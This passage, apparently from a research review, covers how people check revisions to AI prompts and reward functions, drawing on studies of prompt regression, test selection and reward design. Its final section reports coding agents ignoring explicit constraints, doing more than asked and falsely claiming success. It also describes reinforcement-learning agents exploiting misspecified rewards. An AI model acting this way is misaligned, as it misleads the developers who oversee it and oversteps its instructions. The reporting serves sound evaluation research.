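| Did not see them | 51.0% | 54.7% | 7 of 12 |

Accuracy improved by an average of about half a tweet in 50, and ten people finished with a less accurate prompt than they started with. Even so, participants gave the tool an average of 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their prompts. People who reviewed only ten tweets per round reported a somewhat stronger sense of improvement than those who reviewed 50, though this difference could be due to chance.

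The comparisons between groups are weak evidence. One tweet changed a score by two percentage points, so some individual gains and losses must be luck. Of the eight trends that He and colleagues tested, only two were statistically significant, and neither was convincing after allowing for the number of tests. The groups also started at different levels, so some later changes may be scores moving back towards the average.

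Explanations didn't help. People who saw them made smaller changes to their rules, and their own ratings agreed more with one another. He and colleagues think the explanations led people to adopt the model's judgements instead of teaching it their own. Suppose someone reads a tweet as neutral and the model calls it negative. Without an explanation, she might add a rule. If the model gives a plausible reason, she may come to agree with it and leave her rules unchanged.

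The timing of the hand ratings could hide some of this effect. Participants made their answer key at the end, after some had spent about an hour reading explanations. If the explanations had moved their standards towards the model's, the key would have moved too, and even the first prompt would have scored well against it. That could account for part of the difference between 59% and 51%, which He and colleagues attribute to chance. Participants would then have accommodated to the system, and this would have made the prompt look better.

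He and colleagues recommend labelling 50 to 100 items by hand before starting, then hiding those items so that they don't narrow the user's ideas. They did not test this. With those labels, participants could have seen that their revisions weren't helping, although a person whose standard really changes would have to redo some of the labels.

Having the right answers doesn't guarantee much progress either. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) showed two leading models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, a prompt and ten answers that a smaller model had produced with it, each marked right or wrong, and had them rewrite the prompt. On separate test questions, the rewrites raised accuracy by two to three points on a set of puzzles and by a little over four on a set of reasoning problems. When the two models revised prompts they had written themselves, they gained no more than three points.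 But a small model trained to write prompts gained 9.6 points on the puzzles from the same number of cases, so the ten answers contained more useful information than the leading models used.

### Leaving requirements out and putting them all in

How much a check catches depends on what the person checks for. Yang and colleagues built lists of requirements for three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. They took requirements from published prompts, asked a language model to suggest likely problems, and had it examine faulty outputs. For each task they kept 20 requirements that at least one human judge considered important. They then wrote prompts that each stated only some of the 60 requirements, and measured how often the outputs met each requirement.

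Models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt left it out. The drop varied widely, and developers seem to be poor at guessing which requirements they need to state. The models usually met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told, so stating many of them may have been unnecessary. Models most often miss requirements that apply to particular situations, but these made up only 14.3% of the requirements in those prompts.

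A revision that works can also stop working after the model is updated. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases. One 2024 update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce product descriptions that readers could skim. A developer who had checked this in July would have had a regression in August without changing the prompt.

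Stating every requirement as a precaution made models follow them less reliably on average. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama-3.3-70B. About 11% of pairs of requirements interfered with each other. For instance, a request to make an explanation accessible to people with little coding knowledge made models less likely to describe how the code handled errors. In other cases, the model neglected an instruction without any obvious conflict. Yang and colleagues improved Llama's accuracy by 3.8% with an automatic method that removed requirements the model didn't need to be told. The method also shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

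Newer models probably cope better with a list of 19 instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) calls the decline in performance with added instructions a well-replicated finding. But it also describes an earlier study that tested 20 models with up to 500 rules, in which the strongest models held steady up to a point and then got sharply worse. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) found large differences among seven models. Some got worse as rules were added, while others hardly changed within the range tested. A person therefore can't know whether an extra line is harmful without trying it on the model they use.

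Deleting a line can even help. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) removed one constraint from each of about 1,200 programming problems and gave both versions to ten models. On HumanEval, where each problem has only a short description, the share of correct programs fell by 11.8 points on average. On LiveCodeBench, where the problems also include limits, formats and worked examples, it fell by only 0.9 points, because the remaining text often repeated the missing constraint.

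One LiveCodeBench problem asked for the shortest journey visiting a set of cities. When the prompt included a line limiting the length of each road, a model wrote a program that used the longest single road instead of the longest path, so it returned 14 rather than 11. The model wrote a correct program without that line. Akli and colleagues think such details can trigger a memorised solution to another problem.

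This may be right in particular cases, but chance could produce a similar pattern. Akli and colleagues found 27 problems that improved for two or more models, and there would have been about 30 if each model's gains had fallen at random among the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems.

The small average loss on LiveCodeBench also combines many gains and losses on individual problems. After the deletions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54 problems it had previously failed and failed 69 it had previously solved. Someone who reran only the earlier failures would have counted 54 successes and concluded that the shorter prompts were better.

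### When a fix breaks something else

People who revise an instruction naturally check the thing they were trying to fix, but the revision can break something else. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), which examines 13 cases of people building software with AI, describes a person who asked for icons next to the files in a program. The new version showed no icons, and its file preview had stopped working. The repair that restored the preview removed the line numbers. Five of the 13 cases contained a similar chain of breakages.

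Current coding agents still break features that used to work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on 280 series of requests, each asking for successive changes to the same program. For every model, these regressions were the most common kind of first failure, at 37 to 55% of the total. Usually the agent broke a feature it had built for an earlier request. A user who tried only the newest feature would have missed all of these regressions. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the failures by cause. The study also measured regressions in code, and a change to a prompt might cause fewer or more of them.

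Regressions in a language model's behaviour are hard to recognise, because a case that worked yesterday can fail today by chance. Suppose someone has 50 saved cases, and each succeeds 95% of the time under both the old instruction and the new one. Running each case once under the new instruction would produce two or three failures on average, and all would look like regressions. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, treats the definition of a regression in such systems as an open problem.

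In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) propose judging groups of similar cases instead of single ones. If the three failures in the example are a receipt, an invitation and a newsletter, they are probably bad luck. If all three are messages about travel, the new wording has more likely changed how the assistant treats travel. CASPER groups the cases automatically, runs a few from each group after a change, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. In tests on an AI system that repairs software, it found the affected groups sooner than checking in random order. The user can then focus limited testing on those groups, but the method needs detailed logs that someone revising a chatbot prompt won't have.

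### Choosing which cases to read

Most people won't read 150 outputs after each edit, so it matters which ones they read. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) studied which outputs users should check when a system sorts messages into categories and the user is often the only person who knows the right answer.

They compared three ways of choosing messages for the user to check. The first picked messages the classifier was least confident about, the second picked messages unlike anything in the training examples, and the third picked messages containing few of the words that usually give the category away. All three found failures much faster than random selection. One classifier made mistakes on only 3.5% of news stories, but 63% of the stories it was least sure about were mistakes. Ten random stories would have had a 30% chance of including at least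 one mistake, while ten chosen for low confidence would have included about six.

Groce and colleagues also simulated how people might test a classifier without guidance, by checking a typical example of each category or messages full of telltale words. These methods usually did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse, because even a poor classifier tends to get typical cases right.

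Forty-eight people, none of them studying computer science, had ten minutes to find mistakes among 200 messages, 30 of which the classifier had put in the wrong category. Without help, they found an average of 6.5 mistakes. They found 12.2 when the software pointed out low-confidence messages, 10.3 when it pointed out unusual ones, and 10.0 when it pointed out those with few telltale words.

Low confidence isn't much use for finding mistakes made with high confidence. One short message asking for information about the Mission Aviation Fellowship belonged under religion, but the classifier filed it under computers with high confidence. Only nine of the 24 people guided by confidence found the mistake, compared with 19 of the 23 guided by the lack of telltale words. Looking for unusual inputs is also the easiest of these methods to use with a language model, since it doesn't depend on a confidence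 score. The woman with the inbox could check very short messages, or messages from people who have written to her only once.

A sample chosen to find mistakes can't also show how common they are. Anyone who took the 63% as the overall rate would think an excellent classifier was hopeless. To do both, a person needs some unusual cases for finding mistakes and some random ones for estimating their rate.

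### Rerunning a fixed set

Software developers normally rerun a set of tests after every change. Testing prompts is harder because someone has to decide whether each output is acceptable. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, developers of every type of software studied had to assess their prompts' behaviour by hand.

Newer tools automate part of this. *PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026) presents one for systems in which several AI models pass work to each other. The developer supplies a fixed set of test questions, and a language model scores the output of each step and suggests a change to one prompt. If the developer accepts or edits the suggestion, PROTEA reruns the whole set and shows the results side by side. It keeps every version, so the developer can go back if the scores fall.

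At Sony, developers used PROTEA to improve a system that checks documents against dozens of criteria. The system's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 83.9% on several dozen documents. This is a large gain, but no comparison group revised the prompts without the tool. If the developers used the same documents to guide their revisions, some of the gain may also come from prompts that fit those documents too closely. PROTEA rejects prompts that copy test questions directly, but this check can miss rules that are too narrow.

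*SEPO* (2026) describes a program that rewrites prompts automatically. After each edit, it collects the training cases that the edit broke and uses them to guide the next edit. A person could do the same by reading the newly broken cases first.

A fixed test set can preserve mistakes as well as catch them. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined tests that language models wrote for proposed software changes. Some of the changes contained faults, and for 8.4 to 16.9% of those faults, the generated tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct. Most of those tests still did so several changes later, so a developer who fixed the fault would have seen a test fail and might have undone the fix. The same could happen to someone who saves a prompt's current outputs as the standard for future versions without reading them carefully.

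### A procedure for checking a revision

The woman with the inbox could check her next revision in six steps, some of which have much better evidence than others.

1. Save the failing case before changing anything, along with the instruction as it stood. The case here is the electricity bill. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping past failures in a fixed set and running it after every change to the prompt or the model, but doesn't test the recommendation. Saving the old instruction also lets her run it again to see whether the bill goes missing every time or only occasionally.

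2. Write down the general requirement behind the failure. "Never archive bills" might become "keep anything I still have to pay, sign, answer or renew", which would cover the passport letter too. The experiments by Yang and colleagues show that stating a requirement usually makes a model more likely to meet it. None of these studies compared general rules with narrow ones, and a general rule leaves more to the model's interpretation.

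3. Look for cases where the new rule should not apply. A shop's offer that ends on Friday asks for an answer, in a way, and a bill she has already paid still looks like a bill. There is no direct test of this step. It makes sense because requirements often interfere with one another, and because the typical cases that come to mind first are poor at revealing faults.

4. Rerun the old cases, several times each if the results vary. The evidence that fixes break other things is strong, at least for code. The evidence that rerunning old cases leads to better instructions is weaker, because the PROTEA study had no comparison group. She should decide for herself which messages belong in the inbox, since an AI that writes the answer key may write its own mistakes into it.

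5. Test fresh cases, some random and some unusual. The experiment with tweets slightly favours larger samples, but the arithmetic is a better reason to use them. Groce and colleagues provide good evidence for including unusual cases, though from older classifiers. Once she has revised her instruction in response to a case, it belongs with the old ones, because success on it no longer shows that the instruction works on mail she hasn't seen.

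6. Stop on a criterion chosen in advance. Suppose 10% of the assistant's decisions are wrong, and she checks ten after each edit and stops at the first clean batch. Even if her edits do nothing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the first five batches will look clean. A better criterion would be 150 fresh messages in a row without a serious mistake, which would suggest a rate below about 2% if she recognises every mistake. At 15 seconds each, that takes just under 40 minutes.

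The closest evidence on when to stop revising comes from *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), in which a language model repeatedly repaired code that sets up computer systems. Nearly all the improvement came in the first three rounds, while regressions kept accumulating. This is a reason to be wary of endless small edits, but three rounds may be too few or too many for a person revising a prompt, and none of these studies tested a stopping rule for people. A new edit or a change of model restarts the count toward whatever stopping criterion the person chooses.

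## Reward design: a test with a known right answer

The woman with the inbox can't compare her instruction with a correct one, because nobody has written one. Researchers who study prompts have a similar problem, because they usually have to infer what people wanted from transcripts or labels. They can avoid this problem by studying reward design, where they can choose a task in which success is a simple count, ask people to write reward functions for it, and score the functions.

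When an agent behaves badly after training, the fault may lie in the reward function (a specification error) or in the training (an execution error). In a small enough simulated world, a program can calculate the behaviour that would score highest under any given reward function, without training an agent. If that behaviour fails at the task, the reward function is at fault.

People usually design reward functions by trial and error. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023), 22 had refined their most recent reward function this way. Eighteen had judged rewards by watching the agent after training, and seven had closed a loophole after seeing an agent exploit it.

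### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward function in one-hour sessions. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates.

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. The agent has 200 steps, and in each one it can move, eat or drink. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

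Participants wrote the reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, trained an agent, and changed whatever they liked before trying again. On average, they tried 4.1 different reward functions.

Participants had better feedback than most people who revise a prompt. During training, a graph showed the true score, and a map showed where the agent spent its time. Participants could also have used the true score as the reward, by giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. Any of the available algorithms could learn from that, but 97% of participants chose reward values meant to guide the agent, for example by rewarding it for not being thirsty.

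The grid had several possible layouts, and a reward had to work in all of them. Of the 30 final choices, 25 (83%) were valid when the food and water were close together, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 people therefore submitted an overfitted specification. With so few participants, the true opposite-corner rate among people with similar training could plausibly be from about 30% to 65%.

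The software chose a layout at random for each new agent. Only two of the six pairs of corners are diagonally opposite, so someone who trained one agent with a new reward had about a two-in-three chance of not seeing either of them. The woman has the same sampling problem with her mail, except that she has thousands of possible cases.

It isn't clear that revising helped. Participants tried about 123 different rewards, and at least 107 of these (about 87%) were valid in the easy layouts. Of the final choices, 83% were valid, so they were no better than the rewards tried along the way. The comparison is rough because it covers only the easy layouts and counts each reward once, even if several people tried it.

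### One participant's reward

A participant identified as P23 chose these rewards for each step:

| Agent's state | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0.5 |
| Thirsty only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

Booth and colleagues found that this reward was valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners but not when they were in opposite ones, even though the numbers look sensible. The best state has the highest reward, the worst has the lowest, and the other two are in between.

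A simplified calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why. The agent starts at the water and can either stay there or make a trip to the food. If it stays and keeps drinking, it is hungry but not thirsty, and collects 0.5 per step. A trip is better only if it averages more than 0.5 per step. The calculation assumes that later rewards count as much as early ones, that the episode has plenty of time left, and that the agent turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty.

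1. Walking to the food costs nothing compared with staying. The agent is still hungry but not thirsty, so it collects the same 0.5.

2. If the food is *d* steps away, the chance of arriving before thirst strikes is 0.9ᵈ.

3. Once there, the agent eats for an average of 10 steps before it becomes thirsty, since the chance of thirst is 0.1 per step. Each of those steps pays 1.0 instead of 0.5, so the meal gains 10 × 0.5 = 5.

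4. The agent then walks back hungry and thirsty. Each step pays −0.05 instead of 0.5, which is a loss of 0.55. If thirst struck on the way out, the walk back is shorter than *d*. Averaged over all the possibilities, it takes 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵈ) steps.

The net gain from a trip is therefore:

5 × 0.9ᵈ − 5.5 × (1 − 0.9ᵈ)

The shortest and longest distances in P23's grid were 3 and 9 steps.

| | 3 steps apart | 9 steps apart |
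|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the food before thirst strikes | 72.9% | 38.7% |
| Average gain from eating | 3.65 | 1.94 |
| Average number of thirsty steps back | 2.71 | 6.13 |
| Average loss on the way back | 1.49 | 3.37 |
| Net gain from the trip | +2.15 | −1.43 |

At 3 steps, the agent should go and eat, but at 9 steps it collects more reward by staying at the water, hungry, for the whole episode. The break-even point is about 6 steps. Counting 9 steps of eating instead of 10, to allow for the agent getting thirsty during the last one, changes the results to about +1.8 and −1.6 but doesn't change the conclusion.

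Under the true score, staying at the water earns nothing. A trip to the food earns an average of 7.3 hunger-free steps when the food is 3 steps away and 3.9 when it is 9 steps away, so the trip is always worth making. P23 could have fixed the reward by lowering one number, the value for "hungry only", to zero. Even the longest trip would then have a net gain of about 3.6.

### What people thought the numbers meant

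Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and their comments help explain the mistake. Most (83%) decided how good each state was and gave it a number to match. One participant, P25, gave the highest reward to being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest to being both. P25 also judged avoiding thirst to be better than avoiding hunger, and the best behaviour under the resulting reward was to drink forever.

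Any of these judgements might be reasonable on its own, but reinforcement learning maximises total reward over time, so a fairly good state that the agent can stay in indefinitely may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this.

P23, who was one of them, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go" because the agent would rather collect rewards at the water than search for food. This correctly identifies the problem with the reward in the table above. The paper doesn't specify when in the session P23 made the remark, so it may have come too late to use. Or P23 may have thought that 0.5 was small enough to be safe, which was true for layouts with the food nearby.

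The habit of treating rewards as marks out of ten could survive many rounds of trial and error. Half the participants identified a specific problem at least once before changing their reward, so they weren't all guessing. But someone with this habit will respond to a failure by adjusting the marks, and the new marks may look right in the next layout.

### Fitting the algorithm instead of the task

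A reward can also fit one learning algorithm too closely. Booth and colleagues checked for this among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and chosen one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward the person had tried and rejected did clearly better than the final choice with at least one of the algorithms, meaning at least 20,000 more hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes, or four more per episode.

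In the most striking example, P20 rejected a reward that produced about 28 hunger-free steps per episode with one of the algorithms. P20's final choice produced about one hunger-free step every five episodes.

This measure gives each participant several chances to fail, because any reward they rejected can beat the one they chose, with any of the algorithms. When the researchers instead averaged the results over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 people (46%) had overfitted. Participants also had good reason to suit their rewards to their own algorithms, since the researchers offered a bonus for the ten best combinations of the two. A reward designed this way would do harm later if someone reused it with a different algorithm.

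The problem also occurs without human designers. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions automatically and changed only the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value, and at 0.8 it keeps 11%. The reward functions' rankings under the two settings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

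All these results come from one small, artificial world. The one-hour limit may also have hurt the participants' results, since someone with a week could have tried every layout. But the participants were trained, had only four numbers to set, and could see the true score, which few people who revise an AI's instructions can see.

### When AI models do the revising

An AI model can write and test far more rewards than a person can. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing methods that automate the revision loop. In a typical run, Claude Opus 5 writes eight reward functions for a simulated robot. A program trains an agent on each one, picks the best, and sends the results to the model, which writes eight more. After five rounds, the program has trained 40 agents.

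The researchers compared six published methods and found diminishing returns from later rounds. They think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights without changing what the reward measures. People revising prompts also make small edits, which are unlikely to add a requirement nobody has thought of.

In a separate test, one method had 16 attempts at each of ten robot-arm tasks. It either made all 16 at once, with no feedback, or spread them over several rounds, with feedback between rounds. On seven tasks, the choice made little difference. On the other three, which were harder, making all 16 at once gave the worst results. Feedback therefore seems to help when the first attempts leave something to fix, but some of the improvement people credit to revision may come from having more attempts.

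The rewards also didn't get closer to those written by the tasks' designers. On a scale where 0 means that two rewards lead to the same best behaviour and unrelated rewards score about 0.7, the AI's rewards for the robot-arm tasks started at 0.2 to 0.3 and rose slightly. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. This isn't necessarily a failure, because closeness to the designers' reward didn't predict how well an agent performed. Quite different rewards can produce good behaviour in the situations tested, so good behaviour there is weak evidence about what a reward would do elsewhere.

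### The video and the score

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips and rated how fully each agent had completed its task. They compared these ratings with the tasks' own scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of task | Correlation between ratings and scores | Average rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot arm moving objects | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
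| Simple bodies moving or balancing | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| A robot caring for a patient | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| A humanoid walking or crawling | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Ratings matched scores well when success was easy to see, such as whether a drawer was open, but poorly when success depended on force or speed. In the patient-care tasks, the ratings were higher than the scores. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching the right place.

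Sometimes neither the video nor the main score showed how badly an agent had behaved. One agent learned to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm and earned at least 75% of the available reward. At one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A person watching the clip would have needed a force reading to know that. The agent scored poorly on a separate measure designed to reflect human preferences.

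Nine humanoid agents earned more than 75% of the reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed their limbs frantically. To test whether training alone caused this, the researchers wrote two movement routines by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much as the agents, so the reward itself was misspecified. It permitted movements that nobody would call walking or crawling, even though experts had published it as a standard test.

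There were only two raters, and both were authors who knew the purpose of the study. On the clips they both rated, they agreed well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less about naturalness (0.54). The figure of 0.36 for patient care is also very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.76. The odd gaits are better evidence, because a few raters are enough to tell that a gait such as hopping backwards isn't walking.

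Replacing the human raters with an AI would not have solved the problem. Claude Opus 5 also rated the clips, and it was about as accurate as the human raters on poor performances. On the best performances, its ratings were off by an average of 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. An automatic loop that relies on such a judge would get its least reliable feedback when its agents performed well.

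### Checking a reward on paper

A designer can find some faults without training an agent at all. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest comparing two outcomes when everyone agrees which is better. They imagined a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked, then added up what each would earn under nine published reward functions. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where a crash matters less.)

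The designers could easily have missed this while watching their agents. Once a car has learned to drive fairly well, its behaviour reveals little about whether its reward function scores a guaranteed crash above or below staying at home. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error catches catastrophic loopholes, because the agent's behaviour makes them obvious, but that subtler ones are harder to spot.

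They also calculated how much risk each reward accepts. If *p* is the chance of a successful trip, a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when:

*p* × (value of success) + (1 − *p*) × (value of a crash) = value of staying parked

Suppose a successful trip is worth 100, a crash −10 and staying parked 0. These numbers are invented, but they might look reasonable to someone scoring each outcome by how good it seemed. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when *p*, the chance of a successful trip, is 1/11, so driving scores higher even if nine trips in ten end in a crash. For staying parked to score higher whenever more than one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, a crash would have to be worth almost −1,000,000. None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

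P23 could have found the fault in the Hungry Thirsty reward in a similar way, by adding up the rewards for an agent that stays at the water and for one that goes looking for food.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient automates this kind of comparison. A person watches pairs of clips and picks the better clip in each pair, and the coefficient measures how often a proposed reward ranks the clips the same way. If there are no ties, it is agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. A reward that matches the person's choice on 12 of 15 pairs scores (12 − 3) / 15, or 0.6.

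Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners who were setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone saw an expert's choices between clips and the total reward their own current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, which changed as they adjusted the weights. Agents trained on these six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's. Those who saw the coefficient also found the work less demanding.

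The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. The spread of the control group's results implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did, so one more person's success would have doubled the group's average. The benefit of a single number is still interesting because the control group could have counted the agreements themselves. BIRD reports a similar result with AI designers. Only four of the 30 changes it tested clearly helped, and one of those was giving the model a summary of its results.

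The coefficient didn't save much work. People who saw it adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for those who didn't. The coefficient also covers only the differences that appear in the clips. If no clip showed a hard landing, a reward that ignored hard landings could still get a perfect score.

### Writing for one case at a time

Much of the work in reward design comes from regressions, because a weight that suits one environment can spoil the behaviour in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people avoid this by writing a separate reward for each environment. A program then searches for a single goal that explains all of them.

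The program treats each reward as evidence of what the person wants, not as an exact statement of it. It assumes that people tend to write rewards that work in the environment in front of them:

Pr(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

*V* is how well the resulting behaviour serves a possible true goal in that environment, and *β* is the designer's assumed reliability. If *β* is 1 and two rewards lead to behaviour worth 10 and 8 under some goal, a designer with that goal would be e² (about 7.4) times as likely to write the first. The program multiplies these probabilities across all the environments to find the goals that fit best.

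For example, a designer might tune a robot arm in a room with a vase and a table, then in a room with a table and a person. The program can use both to estimate how the robot should trade off the vase against the person, although the designer never had to consider them together.

In two experiments with 90 people recruited online, this took about half as long as writing one reward for every environment. In new environments, the shortfall from ideal behaviour was also about 70% smaller on average. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and had little advantage when every environment contained all of them. Ratner and colleagues showed people the exact path the robot should take, so participants never had to work out what they wanted or judge whether the behaviour was good.

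In easy environments, where many different rewards would have produced the right path, people finished sooner, but the final result was worse in new environments. P23's environment, with food nearby, was easy in this sense because both the true score and a faulty reward led the agent to eat.

### Looking for cases where a reward fails

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) also has a program choose the environments. The program starts with a reward that works in one environment and lists many goals that could explain why the designer wrote it. It then searches for a new environment in which the designer's next reward would narrow the list most. The designer sees how the robot would behave there and revises the reward, and the program searches again.

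In Hungry Thirsty, it would make sense for a program like this to suggest putting the food and water in opposite corners. P23's reward and the true score lead to the same behaviour when the food is close to the water, so testing another close layout would not reveal the difference. When the food is 9 steps away, the agent trained on the true score eats, but the agent trained on P23's reward never leaves the water.

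He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to change lanes among other vehicles and obstacles. Fourteen robotics experts revised rewards over four rounds, using environments chosen by the program, picked at random, or picked as the most crowded. The rewards revised with the program's environments led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road.

Some of the most useful environments looked easy, and testing only crowded roads would have missed them. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars. In others, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which broke none of the researchers' rules but still looked wrong to the experts.

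The program can only suggest environments that its simulator can produce and consider goals made from features that someone has listed. If the list leaves out the force of a robot's touch, the program cannot deliberately search for an environment in which the robot presses too hard. A designer can add a feature later, but only after noticing that it is missing. The experts also came from the researchers' institution, and the car was much simpler than a real one.

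### How far this applies to prompts

The 47% does not estimate how often prompts fail. An agent trained on P23's reward has only four numbers to guide it. A language model given the same goal in words would probably not stand by the water for 200 steps, because it can already interpret "eat as much as possible". Yang and colleagues found that models often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, but an agent trained only on a reward function does not fill in what the function omits. Ignoring how rewards accumulate is also a mistake specific to reinforcement learning.

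Describing a goal in words doesn't remove the difficulty of reward design if a model then has to turn the description into a reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway driving. The results were often no better with an extremely detailed description of the right reward than with no description. Writing a formula differs from following a request, though, so this result is only weak evidence about ordinary prompts. The researchers got better results by asking for choices between imagined outcomes, an approach related to training AI systems on people's feedback.

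People probably overfit prompts too. The participants settled on rewards that worked in the layouts they saw, and a person who revises a prompt after reading a few outputs is in much the same position. Rewards that suited one algorithm and failed with another resemble prompts that get worse after a model update. Because the researchers could calculate which final specifications were wrong, the reward experiments are better evidence that overfitting can happen than of how often it happens to someone who maintains a prompt for months and sees new cases every day.

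They also leave out one of the main benefits of the loop. Everyone in the Hungry Thirsty study had the same fixed goal, so nobody could discover a new requirement by watching the agent, whereas the woman with the inbox might discover one about her receipts.

She could still borrow the idea behind He and Dragan's program. She would write down two plausible versions of what she wants, such as "keep bills" and "keep anything I still have to deal with", and look for messages they treat differently. Both versions keep the unpaid electricity bill, so rerunning the assistant on it can't help her choose. The letter about her passport and a bill she has already paid would help. None of these studies tested this with prompts, and it works only if she can think of a second version that is closer to what she wants than the first.

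## Correcting agents that act on their own

People designing rewards for Hungry Thirsty could watch the true score while they worked, but someone who gives a job to a coding agent usually gets back changed files and a message that the job is done. The agent may have run dozens of commands, and the person has to decide which, if any, to look at.

### What developers complain about

Public records of coding sessions show which failures developers notice, or at least mention. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* draws on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code projects, the latest from April 2026. The researchers counted a failure only when the developer pushed back in the conversation. A language model read each session as a whole, because a complaint may refer to an instruction from several messages earlier, and listed the failures with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model discarded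 claimed failures that the evidence did not support, keeping 16,118 of 29,896.

The second pass was necessary because the model had objected to things that hadn't bothered the developer and had blamed the agent for problems caused by files or commands that the log didn't show. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for missed failures and rated the coverage at 1.77 out of 2. The resulting count of complaints is fairly reliable, but it leaves out developers who fixed the code themselves without complaining and those who never noticed a fault.

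| What went wrong | All episodes | Editor sessions | Command-line sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| It misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| It misdiagnosed the state of the project | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
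| It ran a badly formed command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because an episode can involve several failures. Developers who use an agent inside a code editor tend to work closely with it, while those who run one from the command line tend to give it broader jobs. The two groups also used different agents and worked on different tasks, so the differences between the columns may have other causes.

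Some of the broken constraints were about working habits. Developers told agents to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark a task as done only after explicit approval, and some agents carried on as before despite repeated complaints. Other constraints were about the code. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure.

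False reports usually came from claiming success too early. An agent would announce that an upload had succeeded or that part of a web page now worked, and the developer would reply that this was wrong. There were about 18 such episodes per 100 sessions. *SWE-chat* cites an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of sessions. The two figures may be compatible, because an agent can be wrong about an upload without exaggerating anything else, but the count depends heavily on the definition.

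### When the instruction was already clear

The researchers also labelled the cause of each episode. The most common was a failure to follow a clear instruction (36%). An underspecified instruction contributed to 15%, and in 27% nobody could determine the cause from the log. The other causes included acting before reading enough of the project (11%), expanding the task (9%) and losing track of earlier context (4%).

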